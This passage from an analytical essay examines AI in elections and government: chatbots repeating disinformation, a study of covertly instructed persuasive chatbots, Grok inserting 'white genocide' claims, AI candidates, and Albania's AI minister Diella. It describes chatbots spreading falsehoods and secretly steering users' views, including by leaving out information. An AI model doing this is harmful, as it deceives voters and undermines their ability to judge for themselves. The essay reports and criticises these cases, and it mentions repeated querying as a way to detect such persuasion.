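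In late October, a video linked to Russia falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who distrusts an anonymous video may believe the same claim when it comes from a familiar assistant.

Voters rarely asked chatbots for advice. In the last week of September, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But in a survey described by Xinhua, about 40% of voters had already received election information through an AI summary in a search engine. These summaries can reach people who never chose to discuss politics with an AI, so whoever controls them can get voters' attention more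 easily than a chatbot's owner can.

Counts of advertisements and fake videos show how much campaigns use AI, but not how many votes it changes. Two weeks after the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed AI's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

### A ruler who controls the main chatbot

No experiment has fully tested what happens when a ruler controls the chatbot that most people use. The eight-week study comes closest, because it imitated how an owner could secretly change a chatbot's instructions. Something similar happened in public in May 2025, when users quickly noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had begun inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

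A ruler would have several advantages over Velez and colleagues, who changed only the chatbot's instructions and argued about one policy for eight weeks, with participants who could look elsewhere for information. A ruler could have a chatbot trained to persuade, influence its answers on every subject for years, and block foreign chatbots and newspapers. The chatbot could also mislead people without arguing, for example by omitting a party when someone asked which ones were standing.

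Experience with older media suggests that rulers gain a great deal from controlling all the outlets people can easily turn to. In Peru in the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations bribes of a million dollars or more to slant their coverage. He would have had less reason to pay so much if viewers could easily have switched to an honest station.

But people may trust a chatbot less if they know the government controls it. Guriev and Treisman found that highly educated people in authoritarian states were more aware of censorship than others and more critical of their governments. A state chatbot might therefore work best on people who already believe state television news, and add little to the influence the ruler already has.

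Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. This would work for a company's chatbot in a democracy, where newspapers could publish the results. If a ruler controlled both the chatbot and the newspapers, outsiders might learn how the chatbot misled voters but have no way to tell them before the election.

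## AI candidates and AI officials

Since 2018, people in several countries have put an AI system forward for public office or given one a government title. A human took legal responsibility in each case, because election law and constitutions reserve these offices for people.

| Case | What its backers promised | Human who would hold office | Who controlled the software | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
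| "AI mayor", Tama City, Japan, 2018 and 2022 | Fair decisions, free of personal interests | Michihito Matsuda in 2018 | The campaign | About 4,000, then 516 |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | A voice for people who don't vote | The party's human members | An artists' collective and a technology foundation | None, as it never reached the ballot |
| VIC, Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Decisions based on documents and law | Victor Miller | Miller, using OpenAI's model | 327 |
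| AI Steve, Brighton, UK, 2024 | Policies written and approved by local people | Steve Endacott | Endacott's company, Neural Voice | 179 |
| Diella, Albania, since 2025 | Public contracts free of corruption | Prime Minister Edi Rama | A state agency under Rama | None, as Rama appointed it |

### The candidates

In April 2018, election posters in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, showed a robot with a woman's features. Matsuda, the human candidate, said that software would analyse petitions to the city council, weigh the likely benefits and harms, and treat everyone fairly. He finished last of three candidates with about 9% of the vote. A later campaign, in 2022, won about an eighth as many votes, which suggests that part of the earlier support was curiosity.

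Denmark's Synthetic Party was partly an art project. Its figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, trained on the programmes of small Danish parties going back to 1970. The party said it wanted to represent the fifth or so of Danes who don't vote. Its best-known policy was a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average wage. It needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in the 2022 general election, but reportedly had 11 shortly before the vote. Its claim to be a public voice was weak, because the programmes of small parties show what those parties wanted, which may not be what non-voters want.

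Miller went furthest in promising to obey a machine. He wanted to be mayor of Cheyenne in name only. He would give council papers to VIC, a customised version of ChatGPT, and vote according to its output. He had the idea after the city refused his anonymous request for public records, which he thought an AI that knew the law would have granted. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could run for office, but the county clerk kept Miller on the ballot under his own name. He won about 3% of the vote in the August primary.

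OpenAI then shut down VIC for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to rebuild the chatbot. If he had been mayor, a company in San Francisco could have removed the city's decision-maker without asking anyone in Cheyenne. Miller could also have ignored VIC whenever he liked, since no law would have held him to his promise. VIC therefore had none of the power of Alexander's President Claude, although its publicity was similar.

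AI Steve was a candidate in the British general election of July 2024. Residents of Brighton could talk to it at any hour and suggest policies, and it could reportedly hold up to 10,000 conversations at once. Volunteers would then score the suggestions. Steve Endacott, who would have held the seat, promised to vote in Parliament for any suggestion that more than half of the volunteers supported. He won 0.3% of the vote. Even if he had won, a policy that most volunteers supported might not have had majority support in Brighton, because the volunteers would have been people who chose to take part.

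These results are weaker evidence against government by AI than they look. Candidates without a major party usually do badly, and anyone who voted for VIC had to trust Miller as well as his chatbot. The software was also much less capable than today's, particularly in Tama in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. But the results suggest that people who approve of AI politicians in a survey rarely vote for one. Nearly a third of Britons in IE University's 2021 survey did not oppose AI seats in parliament, but hardly any Brighton voters chose an AI candidate.

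### How a chatbot became a minister

Albania gave an AI called Diella a title without asking voters. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it answers questions and issues documents with an electronic stamp. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions and digitally sealed 36,000 documents, according to ebizforum's promotional profile, *Diella*. It runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

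On 11 September 2025, Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid independently and objectively, and make Albania's public tenders "100% free of corruption". The Express Tribune reported that the government gave no details of how humans would oversee Diella or what would prevent manipulation.

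The actor Anila Bisha learned of the appointment when she saw a minister with her face and voice on television. She had signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the government to use them for one year and only for the assistant on e-Albania, according to her court filing. She sued for €1 million and asked a court to suspend the use of her likeness until it ruled. The government said her claim had no basis. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) reports that Bisha sometimes worried about what her double would say, and that strangers addressed her as "Minister Diella". The lawsuit concerns personal data, so a ruling would not settle whether an AI can be a minister.

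### The anti-corruption reasoning

Rama's argument begins with family ties in Albania, which he called a "country of cousins" where it is hard to be completely fair, according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*. An official who compares bids may be related to a bidder, owe one a favour or take a bribe. An AI has no relatives and no use for a bribe, so these motives would disappear if it judged the bids.

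Albania does have the corruption problem he describes. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that prosecutors had brought cases against 30 former high officials and that courts had convicted 10 officials of corruption. Albania also has to reduce corruption to join the European Union, and Rama hopes it will join by 2030.

But officials can rig a tender before anyone compares the bids, by writing requirements that favour one company. Suppose an agency needs a computer system worth €2 million. It sets a price limit of €4 million and demands a certificate that only one company holds. That company bids €3.9 million. Even an impartial AI would give the company the contract, because it is the only bidder that qualifies under the rules.

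Brojka warns that an AI trained on contracts awarded through hidden corruption would keep favouring the same companies, and that its apparent neutrality would help legitimise the result. One Albanian made a similar point on Facebook: "Stealing will continue and Diella will be blamed" (Arise News' *Albania appoints AI bot Diella as minister to oversee public procurement*).

### The investigation of Diella's makers

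The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. The agency is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times. In December 2025, a court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's tenders.

Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices. *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, a critical commentary by The Albanian Mechanism, reports that prosecutors also accuse the agency of declaring some contracts secret so that it could disqualify companies without security clearance. A businessman who had challenged several tenders was allegedly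 kidnapped and told to withdraw his complaints or be shot.

By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two company owners, but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), so the case doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But if the allegations are true, most of the corruption took place before the bids were compared or after a rival complained, so an impartial judge of bids would have missed it.

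The investigation also shows that when software replaces a corruptible official, the people who control the software face the temptation instead. Someone who wanted to fix many tenders could try to influence the few people who maintain the system rather than bribe a different official for each tender. Jakes reported in the *New York Times* in January that the case had raised questions about whether programmers could make an AI minister overlook evidence of corruption. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told her that the government had not interfered in the investigation. Human prosecutors in a special unit that Albania set up in 2019 uncovered the alleged scheme.

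### The constitutional objection

Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. The opposition Democratic Party said it would ask the Constitutional Court to review the president's decree on Diella. Its leader, Sali Berisha, accused the president of seriously violating the constitution, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends "Dielle" to Constitutional*. When Rama presented his government to parliament, opposition members banged their fists and shouted until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

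In a video shown to parliament, Diella's avatar said it was hurt by being called unconstitutional for not being human, and that it had no ambitions or personal interests. This addresses worries about its motives but not the objection itself, which is about eligibility and responsibility. A human minister who breaks the law can be questioned, dismissed or imprisoned, but these measures would do little to hold a chatbot responsible.

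The decree partly avoided the problem by making Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. If Diella holds a minister's powers, it does so without being eligible. If Rama holds them, the appointment may be lawful, but Diella is a minister only in name, and companies that lose contracts can still blame the prime minister.

### What Diella has decided

No public evidence shows that Diella has awarded a contract or rejected a bid. In February 2026 it was still a chatbot, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that nothing public showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Jakes reported that it would soon summarise bids to help assess which company was best qualified. In August the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

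Rama's descriptions of its role have changed. He once said that AI would run 95% of the procurement process and that the system, a joint project with Microsoft, would be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfax News. In Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, he spoke of handing the whole process to AI, mostly without humans. But on 17 November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, he said the government was ready to begin building the new electronic system. Humans would still make the decisions, according to the government's own account in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*.

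The latest plan leaves the final decision to officials but gives Diella a role in more of the process. Diella would gather information about each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect the paperwork themselves. It would also oversee technical specifications and price limits. This is an improvement on judging bids alone, because comparing a €4 million limit with market prices might show that the system should cost €2 million. Officials would still have to be willing to act on the AI's warning, and their decision offers little protection if they approve almost everything it recommends, as the Polish employment clerks did.

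Rama's main safeguard is that anyone with an interest in a tender can check each step by hand, as he explained in the Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*. These checks could expose a wrong score or a missing document. They would be less help to a company that could see the tender was unfair but was too frightened to complain, and the alleged kidnapping was meant to create that kind of fear.

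Claims that Diella has already reduced corruption are hard to believe. Jakes cites a December 2025 analysis by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that the AI minister had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But eleven months later, Rama was only about to start building the system. Rama's own figures suggest that other reforms improved procurement. Procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and Diella was a minister for less than four months of that period.

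Even those figures can miss corruption. Rama pointed out that only 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. But a tender in which two of three companies are disqualified on a pretext still counts as having three bidders. To find out whether Diella helps, auditors would have to compare prices and complaints in similar tenders with and without it. They can do that only once it has a role in some tenders.

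So far, Diella has mostly been a public assistant and a spokesperson. Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That promise is closer to what Diella does. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented the procurement reform in a video message in November.

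### More assistants

Rama announced a second AI, Gjoni, the same day. It will handle various procurement processes alongside Diella, according to Gazeta Shqip's *"Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni", kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin*. Rama hopes that once the two AIs play a larger part, losing bidders will believe they lost fairly. Such confidence in the AIs would be valuable if the tenders were fair, but it would make companies less likely to look for faults in unfair ones.

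The government also plans 83 AI assistants for members of parliament and expects them to be working by the end of 2026. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest replies during debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. Rama has said the assistants are for his Socialists, who hold 83 of the 140 seats. Members could ignore the advice, so the assistants would be tools, the role for AI that most people accept in surveys. But if AKSHI ran them as it runs Diella, an agency under the prime minister would be briefing the members whose votes keep him in office and who are supposed to hold him to account.
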